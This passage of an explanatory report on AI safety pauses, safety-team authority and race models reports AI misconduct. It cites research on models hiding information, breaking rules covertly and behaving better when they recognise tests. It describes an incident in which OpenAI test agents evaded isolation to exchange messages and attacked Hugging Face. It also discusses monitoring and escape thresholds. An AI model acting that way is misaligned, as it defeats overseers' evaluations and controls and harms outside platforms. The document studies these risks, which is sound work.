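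The best choice depends on how much the additional work helps and on who takes over if the company falls behind. Assume, purely for illustration, that the takeover risk is 50 percent without a pause. If the company stays ahead, the risk falls to 40 percent after two months of safety work, 30 percent after five and 25 percent after eight. If the follower overtakes it, the risk is whatever the follower's own system carries:

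| Pause | Chance of still being ahead | Overall risk if the follower's is 30% | If it is 50% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 months | 2/3 | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| 8 months | 1/3 | 28% | 42% | 55% |

For example, the five-month pause with a 50 percent follower gives 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 50, or about 37 percent. The company should pause for only two months if the follower is reckless, but for eight if the follower is careful, even though the company will probably lose its lead. A company that considers only its chance of staying ahead would choose two months every time.

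The company doesn't have to decide the length of the pause at the start. If the follower still hasn't caught up just after month three, the lead must be six or nine months, and a five-month pause is certain to end before the follower catches up. But the company can learn this only by staying paused, and in one case out of three it will lose its lead by doing so. It may not even notice the loss, since the follower could keep its new model secret. Better information about competitors before the pause is therefore very valuable, even if it only rules out the three-month case.

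Greenblatt and Larsen would adjust the length of the pause as evidence comes in. Signs of scheming, or slow progress towards a safe handoff, are reasons to pause for longer, and fast-moving competitors are a reason to end the pause sooner. Unfortunately, reasons to extend the pause and reasons to end it can arise at the same time.

### Deciding that the work is done

A company could justify ending the pause with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To justify handing work over to AI systems, it could argue that the systems are aligned and will stay aligned until they finish the work, and that the remaining safeguards would still work if the systems were misaligned. It could add that more research under human supervision would achieve little, or that the systems have incentives to be as careful as people would be. Several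 of these arguments are better than one, as long as they don't all rely on the same test.

The systems must also be good at the work. Redwood Research worries most about conceptual research, where people can't easily check the answers. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest giving AI systems problems that experts have solved but not published, and seeing whether the systems find the same ideas. In another test, a system gets only what people knew in 2005 and proposes strategies, which people can then judge with hindsight. Kirgis and colleagues ran the first kind of test with their two unpublished papers, and the agents failed.

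Some tests have to stay out of training. If a model does very well on the tests it trained on and badly on others, it has probably learned those tests rather than the intended behaviour. Greenblatt and Larsen would take the withheld tests from different kinds of tasks, because a model that has learned one narrow trick may also pass a slightly altered version of the same test.

Withheld tests become less reliable with reuse, however. If researchers try five versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a withheld test, they have started to select for that test, even though no model trained on it. A company that retrains its model eight times in four months would ideally have a fresh set of tests for each round and another for the final decision, and it has to write most of them before the pause.

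Outside reviewers can question assumptions that everyone inside the company shares, and they have less to lose from a delay. But reviewers who arrive when a pause begins may still be learning how the company works when it has to decide whether to resume. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on their study of its progress, nearly two thirds of a four-month pause. Reviewers should therefore be in place before the pause, have access to the same models and records as the company's staff, and see the failed tests as well as the passed ones.

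### How the judgement goes wrong

If a test catches a model doing something that looks like scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen are unsure whether the company should train the behaviour away. The model may only learn what gets it caught, and the company loses a source of further evidence. They see a better case for such training when the company has many independent ways of detecting misbehaviour, or when it is so desperate that even a slight improvement is worth having. Before training the behaviour away, the company should reconsider how it uses the model, tell the public, and keep records that sceptical outsiders could verify. It should also try to prevent its AI systems from learning that it has caught them.

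AI models can already often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both found tests easier to recognise when an AI agent was carrying out a task, the kind of test that matters most before a handoff.

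*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) examines covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Deliberative alignment training reduced these from 13 percent to 0.4 percent of cases in OpenAI's o3. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and it's hard to say how much.

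These models are old by now, but test recognition was still a concern in 2026, when Chen and colleagues screened their training methods for it. Redwood Research's plan for testing assumes that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently in tests. Redwood says scheming is a large part of the difficulty, so the most detailed part of the plan starts only after much of the hardest work is done.

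A company can make its tests more realistic or judge its systems by their ordinary work. Ordinary work provides useful evidence about everyday tasks, but nobody can observe in advance how a system will behave once it has real control over the company's future AI. The decision to hand over that control always has to rely on evidence from situations in which people could intervene, even though they can't intervene after the handoff.

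The deadline causes a different kind of error. Suppose a company estimates that handing off now carries a 45 percent takeover risk. With three months of lead left, it might reduce that to 35 percent, so it should keep working. Three months later, the work has failed and the estimate is still 45 percent. If the follower is about to take the lead with a system that has a 60 percent risk, the company should now hand off, even though its own system is no safer than before.

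Redwood Research accepts this logic and warns that a handoff may eventually look better than the alternatives while still being extremely risky. Going ahead can be the right decision, but people under pressure will be tempted to describe it as a finding that the system is safe. They may also exaggerate how reckless the follower is, since that justifies almost any risk of their own. A company could guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence would show that a system is safe, and by recording its risk estimate separately from its decision. Everyone would then at least know if the company went ahead with a system that didn't meet its own standard.

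### Letting a competitor overtake

A company that can't make its systems safe in time could also stay paused and lose first place. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self-immolation". The company would stop improving capabilities, put all its resources into safety, and give the results to whoever eventually carries out a handoff. Governments and competitors would also be more likely to believe the company's warnings because it was sacrificing its own position.

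Bostrom thinks that if the case for more precautions is very clear, a competitor that catches up might agree to stop too, which would extend the pause. Each additional competitor would have to agree as well, and eventually one would probably refuse.

Being overtaken also makes the company's research less relevant. Suppose the company has a six-month lead and pauses for a year, while the follower keeps to its expected pace. By the end of the pause, the follower is six months past the level at which the company stopped. In a slow transition, the follower's systems are only 1.4 times as capable as the ones the company is studying, and much of the safety work should still apply. In a fast transition, they are 64 times as capable, and the work may be out of date.

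The strongest objection to letting competitors overtake is that they may not use the safety methods, or may use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen take this objection seriously but point out how convenient it is for a company that wants to stay ahead. They think a company is quite unlikely to choose to be overtaken, since its chief executive would normally push hard against it, but they find it quite plausible that people will look back on that choice as obviously right. A company could test the objection before its lead runs out by offering a competitor a finished safety method and seeing whether the competitor uses it.

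## The authority a safety team needs inside the project

Safety researchers are often the people at an AI company who most want a pause, but they usually have no authority to order one. They can only recommend it to managers, who also hear from the people building the next model and the people selling the current one. How well the company uses its lead depends on which decisions its safety researchers can make, or at least block.

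### Six kinds of decision

A safety team can have a strong say in some decisions and none in others:

| Decision | What goes wrong if safety staff have no say |
|---|---|
| Starting and stopping training runs | The pause never begins, and nobody goes back to an earlier version of a model when an audit finds a problem |
| Using a model inside the company | A misaligned system can sabotage research or escape before release |
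| Releasing a model | The company sells the model before the tests are complete |
| Dividing up computing power and staff | Safety researchers can't run enough tests or retrain the model |
| Access to information | Safety researchers test a model without knowing how their colleagues trained it or which tests it has already failed |
| Sharing work outside the company | Outsiders can't check the safety case, and competitors can't adopt the safe design |

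A company can use its lead for safety only if someone has the authority to stop training runs and give the computing power to safety researchers. The power to block a release achieves much less. Suppose a safety committee holds back a model for four months while the company keeps training its successor. The committee has more time to test the first model, and the public is safer from it. But the company has kept advancing, so it has used none of its lead, and the successor is now the system that most needs testing.

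Models can also do harm long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but some 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists several chances the company missed. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop testing. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and three days later the company resumed testing. The monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests.

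Power over releases would have been no help here, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. A team with power over internal use could have stopped the tests in June if someone had told it about them. Written rules can also neglect internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, covers models that only its own staff use. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that a newer, weaker document, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's AI safety law, mostly covers models for outside customers. OpenAI risks penalties under that law if it violates the newer document.

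OpenAI can now stop such work much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that uses AI agents also needs an approved safety case. The central system solves much of the technical problem of stopping a job, but a safety team may still need a manager's permission to stop one.

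### Ten people with a small budget

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines a company that occasionally talks about AI risk but where only ten of the staff take misalignment seriously. As in many start-ups, people there can mostly start whatever work they like, but the ten have very little political capital. They can continue only as long as the company finds it easier to let them work than to fire them.

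The ten must therefore choose safety measures that need few resources and barely affect anyone else's work, because colleagues will undo whatever slows them down. They can keep the complicated parts within their team, for example by running the system that monitors the company's AI systems. They can also collect evidence of danger that might persuade management, and try to train a model they would trust with later research. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. They would also have help from worried researchers elsewhere, who are far more numerous.

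Shlegeris sometimes imagines that the ten-person safety team gets 3 percent of the company's computing power. Dividing it equally among a thousand researchers would give the team 1 percent. The person who had argued for 3 percent expected some of the team's projects, such as monitoring, to look sensible even to colleagues who don't share its worries. One critic guessed 0.3 percent, because safety teams need less computing power than capability teams and this company would value their work less.

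The same critic's more basic objection was that almost nothing useful leaves everyone else's work unchanged, since even getting information in a large company means interrupting somebody. The critic made a partial exception for systems that check internal AI use after the fact, particularly if they also produce analyses the company wants. A defender of the scenario replied that the critic was generalising from Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated. The defender did agree that some of the ten would need political skills that are rare among safety researchers.

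Even measures that need little from the company may fail if it shuts the ten out. It may stop information from passing between teams, perhaps to protect its lead from leaks. The ten then can't audit a risky project and have to ask the people running it to do so. The company may also decide that worried researchers cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or AI systems may take over so much of the work that a small trusted group can run the most important project in secret. The timing would be particularly bad, since the roadmap for Plan C has the company pause at about the same point.

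Safety staff with good access can still lose their positions. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes the company saying they had mishandled sensitive information. People familiar with the matter had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the information went to an outside safety organisation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they acted within the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and have to guess the rules. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*.

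Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but under either one, safety researchers who depend on outside experts need clear written permission to work with them. Ten may also be too low for OpenAI, since Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower progress, although signing a petition doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a training run.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can ask the organisations to remove confidential evidence from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms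 it or they can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it much weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

### Guaranteed resources and a veto

A stronger safety group would have a guaranteed share of the company's computing power and the right to block dangerous steps. It could then build its tests long before a pause. To see how much the share matters, compare it with a four-month pause in which safety gets all of the company's research computing power:

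time needed to use as much = 4 months ÷ share

| Share for safety research | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3% (the critic's guess for the ten people) | 111 years |
| 3% (Shlegeris's guess) | 11 years |
| 6% (Anthropic's share in one week of July 2026) | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 20 months |

A safety group with a fifth of the company's computing power could do as much computation in 20 months as the whole company could during its pause, but a group with 3 percent would never get close to that amount. The table assumes the company's total computing power stays constant and leaves out the advantage of studying the most advanced system.

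The veto would let the group refuse a handoff or a new training run until the evidence is good enough. But a veto can't make anyone do safety work. Capability researchers who aren't allowed to train a larger model may work on products instead. A group that knows nothing about competitors could withhold approval for so long that a reckless competitor overtakes the company, so the group needs to see the company's estimates of its lead as well as its test results.

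OpenAI came close to such a guarantee in 2023, when it promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist and a member of its board.

The words "so far" weakened the promise considerably. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20 percent of its 2023 total is less than 7 percent of the total a year later and about 2 percent after two years. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought even 3 percent of a company's current computing power would probably be more than OpenAI had promised, and said the company later took the promise back.

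In May 2024, Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI, which dissolved their team and moved the remaining members into other research (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team had well-known leaders and a public promise of computing power, but the managers who made that promise could also break it. A guarantee would be worth more if it applied to the company's current total and if someone outside management could enforce it.

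### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to be independent of management in this way, but it wasn't at first. OpenAI set it up soon after the end of Superalignment. Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee and gave it the power to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

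The committee gained further protection in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit kept control of the new for-profit company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for letting the plan go ahead. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, not shareholders' financial interests. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases.

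The committee has used this authority. Kolter testified in court in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its questions had held up a model while staff gathered more data. He said nobody had resisted. This is encouraging, and it suggests that a veto can delay a model without being formally used. However, the length of the delays isn't in his testimony, and a committee that can get an extra week may not be able to get four months.

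It is also unclear whether the committee could impose a pause. It has a contractual right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't said publicly what that phrase covers. If it covers training runs, the committee could stop capability work, but if it covers only releases, the company could keep developing more capable models while the committee blocked their release.

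The committee may also lack the information it needs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised internal board on May 12, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

The part-time committee's expert support inside OpenAI may also have weakened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in late July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that its experts on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. If no single team assesses all the risks together, the committee will find it harder to do so itself.

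In a serious dispute, the committee would probably need the support of the rest of the nonprofit's board. Nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company. The exceptions are Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who disputed Bostrom's fast scenario. California, which negotiated many of these safeguards, is now suing the company. The state's attorney general blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but no court has tested that claim yet.

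### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main safety body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has power over people rather than models. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is legally a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of particular beneficiaries, and that the trustees get advance notice of certain important actions by the board. According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of the board.

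The trust can't order a pause or dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. If management refused to pause, the trust would have to persuade the directors to overrule it, or replace them with directors who would. Even if this worked, it could use up weeks of a short lead.

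The trust may also lack the votes to overrule the founders. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly AI-written summary of CTV News coverage, the trust elects three directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If this is right, the trust needs the seventh director's vote to win a dispute with the founders.

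The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. This protects them from investors who might object to an expensive pause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the prospectus warns of decisions that could hurt the company's financial interests. But the same votes would also protect the founders if they decided to race ahead.

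### The board that removed Altman

Even the power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, including Sutskever, who was then leading the Superalignment team and had signed the employees' letter himself after the vote.

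Customers put pressure on the company too. TheWrap reported that businesses that had built their products entirely on GPT-4 started looking for another supplier. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, was asked whether something similar could happen there. She said she thought it could.

The board didn't say that it was trying to prevent a particular danger, so this wasn't a test of a safety pause. Directors might keep many more of their staff if they could show them a model that had been caught deceiving its developers. But a pause would also threaten the value of employees' shares, and competitors would gladly hire anyone who wanted to keep building larger models. Directors who want to impose a pause need the support of enough researchers to do the safety work.

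The employees won because OpenAI was worth very little without them. That may no longer be true once AI systems can do most of the research. A threat to leave would then be less effective, whether staff were demanding a pause or trying to end one. Safety researchers who want to use this leverage should use it early, for example to secure binding agreements that guarantee resources and a veto.

### Leaders who want to spend the lead

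A chief executive who wants to pause and has the board's support can influence all six kinds of decision at once. The company can stop training and move its capability researchers to safety work, along with the computing power they were using. It can also choose how much of the lead to keep in reserve. Neither the ten people nor a group with a veto could do this alone.

Leaders sometimes put safety first. OpenAI's management held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company also paused some training that year. But a leader who can pause work without anyone else's agreement can usually resume it the same way. A safety group with a veto is most useful when a competitor gets close, because it can refuse to agree that the work is done.

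Shlegeris writes that a truly cautious developer would want less than a 1 percent chance that its AI systems escape during their first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent even if they try fairly hard to get around its safeguards. He doubts that companies will hold themselves to this while competing. Leaders who want to use their lead for safety could still adopt such a standard before the pause and give someone else the right to enforce it.

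### The Manhattan Project scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had knowledge that the American government needed, but they had little say over how it used the bomb. *Are you really in a race?* tells their story as a warning to AI researchers. Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could lead to. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American bomb project. German scientists had been first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

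Germany decided against a large bomb project in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Americans didn't know this, so their scientists spent about three years racing against a country that had no large bomb project. At its peak, the American project cost 0.4 percent of US yearly economic output.

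Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the bomb. That July, 70 scientists signed Szilárd's petition to ask that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision personally. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan within weeks. The scientists had joined without securing any right to stop the project or decide on the bomb's use, and once the bomb worked, the government hardly needed their agreement.

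*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by about a decade, because the United States would have found it hard to justify such spending in peacetime. This is speculative, and the scientists' fear was reasonable in 1939. Countries also underestimate their rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build a bomb, but the Soviets took four, with a lot of help from spies.

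Access to secret information doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military. He saw classified estimates that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and he believed he was helping to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961, a new estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. AI researchers whose managers tell them a competitor is three months behind are in a similar position. They need to know where the number comes from and should be free to ask outsiders about it.

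Unlike the physicists, today's AI researchers aren't working in the middle of a world war, and they can usually find another employer quickly. A researcher who joins a company because a dangerous competitor seems close could ask beforehand what will happen if that turns out to be wrong, and who would then have the right to stop.

### Staying or leaving

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on the bomb, and the project continued without him. Safety researchers today face a similar choice when they think their company is careless. They may be able to make its systems somewhat safer if they stay, but leaving would let them speak more freely and stop contributing to something they consider dangerous.

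Shlegeris usually advises people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He says one more safety researcher matters less at Anthropic because it already has many people who would try to put reasonable safety measures in place. He says most of the people he has talked to left because they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Those reasons don't mean they could have achieved nothing by staying.

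His readers objected that the people who leave know their company far better than outsiders do, so their decision is evidence that staying achieves little. Another reader counted around six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, did the same in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the company's culture, in which people hurry from one launch to the next, and wants AI companies to become as careful as nuclear power plants. A person with his experience can probably get more public attention by leaving than by writing another safety report.

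A more serious objection to staying is that it speeds up the race. Safety work can make products better, as training on human feedback did for chatbots, and a respected safety team can help a company recruit and reassure governments. But the direct effect of a few people is probably small. If ten safety researchers in a company of a thousand helped capabilities as much as the average employee, they would speed up its progress by about 1 percent, or less than four days a year. Building tests that save a week of the pause could easily be worth more than that.

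The charge is much stronger against people who start a project or persuade others to pay for one, as Szilárd did. Leaving a project can also speed up the race. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and presented their new company as more concerned with safety, but they created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. A researcher who leaves to work for a government, a university or an independent testing organisation is much less likely to have that effect.

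A safety researcher has less reason to stay as the company takes away their access. Researchers who can no longer see training data or failed tests, and whose colleagues keep undoing their safety measures, can do little that an outsider couldn't. It would help to decide in advance which of these losses would justify leaving, because each may seem too small to resign over when it happens.

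## Whether a leading project will give up part of its lead

Managers who take the danger seriously and have the authority to order a pause may still decide against one, because their competitors will use the time to catch up. Bostrom's timing model leaves out competitors, but an earlier model he helped build focuses on them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety a team would give up to finish first.

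### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first:

score = c − s

Precautions therefore slow a team down as much as an equal loss of capability would. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

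A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it works, while at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can finish first only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower's expected utility is then:

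if it overtakes the leader: just under s − Δ

if it lets the leader win: s × (1 − e)

Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as:

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), and therefore s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader's utility from winning is s, so it wants the highest safety level at which the follower still has no reason to overtake. That level is Δ ÷ e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. A leader with a gap of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.2 at full enmity, with an 80 percent chance of disaster, and 0.4 at half enmity, with a 60 percent chance.

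This is the most safety the leader can keep, and it may have to keep less, because a follower that expects to lose anyway is no worse off if it drops all its precautions. If it does, the leader has to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to stay ahead, even at half enmity.

The formula is easier to compare with a real lead if we convert it into months. Suppose complete safety takes ten months of extra work, so that a two-month lead is a gap of 0.2. At full enmity, the leader can do two months of that work. At half enmity it can do four, because the follower would rather do two months of safety work itself and lose than win with a more dangerous system. To do all ten months, the leader needs a ten-month lead at full enmity but only a five-month lead at half enmity.

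### More teams, more enmity and more information

For larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's.

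The first situation has the simplest solution. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win. But with n equally placed teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The two effects balance when:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the number of teams therefore costs as much safety as doubling the enmity. The table gives the chance of a disaster in all three situations when µ is 2, so that the best possible team is ahead of the worst by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

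| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging would also reduce the number of teams, and more teams usually mean more risk. However, when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In that case, additional teams make the race slightly safer if skill matters enough.

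Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At full enmity, it is most dangerous when all capabilities are known to everyone. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, the race can be more dangerous if teams know only their own capability than if they know everyone's. In a two-team race at full enmity, both teams choose complete safety if they have no information. If they can see each other's capabilities, the leader's gap is less than 1 three times out of four, and the leader then has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

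A company planning a pause still needs to know how long its lead is. But it may learn that the lead is too short to be worth giving up, or a follower with the same information may learn that it could catch up. This information probably makes the outcome safer if the company is committed to safety, and more dangerous if it mainly wants to win.

### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model chooses only once, so it can't pause, learn something from its most advanced system and then resume. A team also knows exactly how safe it is, which no real company does, and each additional bit of safety sets the team back as much as the last.

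In the model, the race also ends with the first AI. If the winner's system works, a careless follower can't build a dangerous one two months later, so the model overstates what a leader gains by being careful. A follower also can't adopt the leader's safe design, which makes the model too pessimistic in that respect.

Later models change some of these assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that *Racing to the Precipice* assumes a disaster harms every team equally. The 2021 paper also adds a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share very large profits from AI. This should work much like lower enmity, since a team that gets part of the winnings loses less when another team wins.

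*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds. Careful developers give up some of their payoff in each round and advance at normal speed, while careless ones give up nothing and advance faster. But a careless developer may suffer a disaster of its own and lose everything it has gained. This gives it a selfish reason to be careful, which is missing from the original model, where a team that cuts corners passes most of the harm on to others.

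*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that players will race however terrible the catastrophe would be. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, D its cost to each player, W the value of winning and L the value of losing:

racing and winning: (1 − p) × W − p × D

letting the rival win: (1 − p) × L − p × D

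If the probability of catastrophe, p, is the same whoever wins, the expected loss p × D cancels out of the comparison, and winning is better whenever W is larger than L. But p can differ between projects. If a leader halves its own system's risk with four months of safety work, that reduction is a good reason both to do the work and to want to win afterward.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a leader that slows down may lose less ground than in the original model, because its follower may slow down a little too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

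Some of the newest models support parts of the 2013 paper and contradict others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the industry into more companies shifts resources towards speed, which agrees with the 2013 paper's result on the number of teams. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but they cannot if it is high enough, so the size of the danger does matter in their model.

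Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back, which is almost the opposite of the 2013 result. The difference probably comes from repetition. In a single race, a team that can't see its rival never learns that the race is close. When two firms hold back over a long period, each needs to see that the other hasn't secretly sped up. A company considering a pause by itself is closer to the single race, and two companies slowing down together are closer to the repeated case.

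*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into three parts: wanting rewards sooner, bearing only part of the cost of a disaster, and wanting to beat competitors. A longer lead eases only the third. A company with no serious competitor could still hurry because its investors want profits soon, or because most of the people a disaster would harm are outside the company.

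### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The race would change considerably if every follower made this promise and kept it.

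In the model's terms, OpenAI is promising to have no enmity towards a careful leader. That leader could then choose complete safety however small its lead, because OpenAI wouldn't try to overtake it. But OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to success. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which gives it a reason to keep competing until the promise applies.

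OpenAI's promise to step aside covered what it would do when it was behind. It didn't commit OpenAI to giving up part of its own lead, and it wouldn't have helped a leader whose closest follower was some other company. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that no longer include stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). Sam Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has less reason to help one careful project finish first.

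### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was more relevant to a leader. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which has no exception based on what competitors are doing.

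Anthropic dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 explains that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

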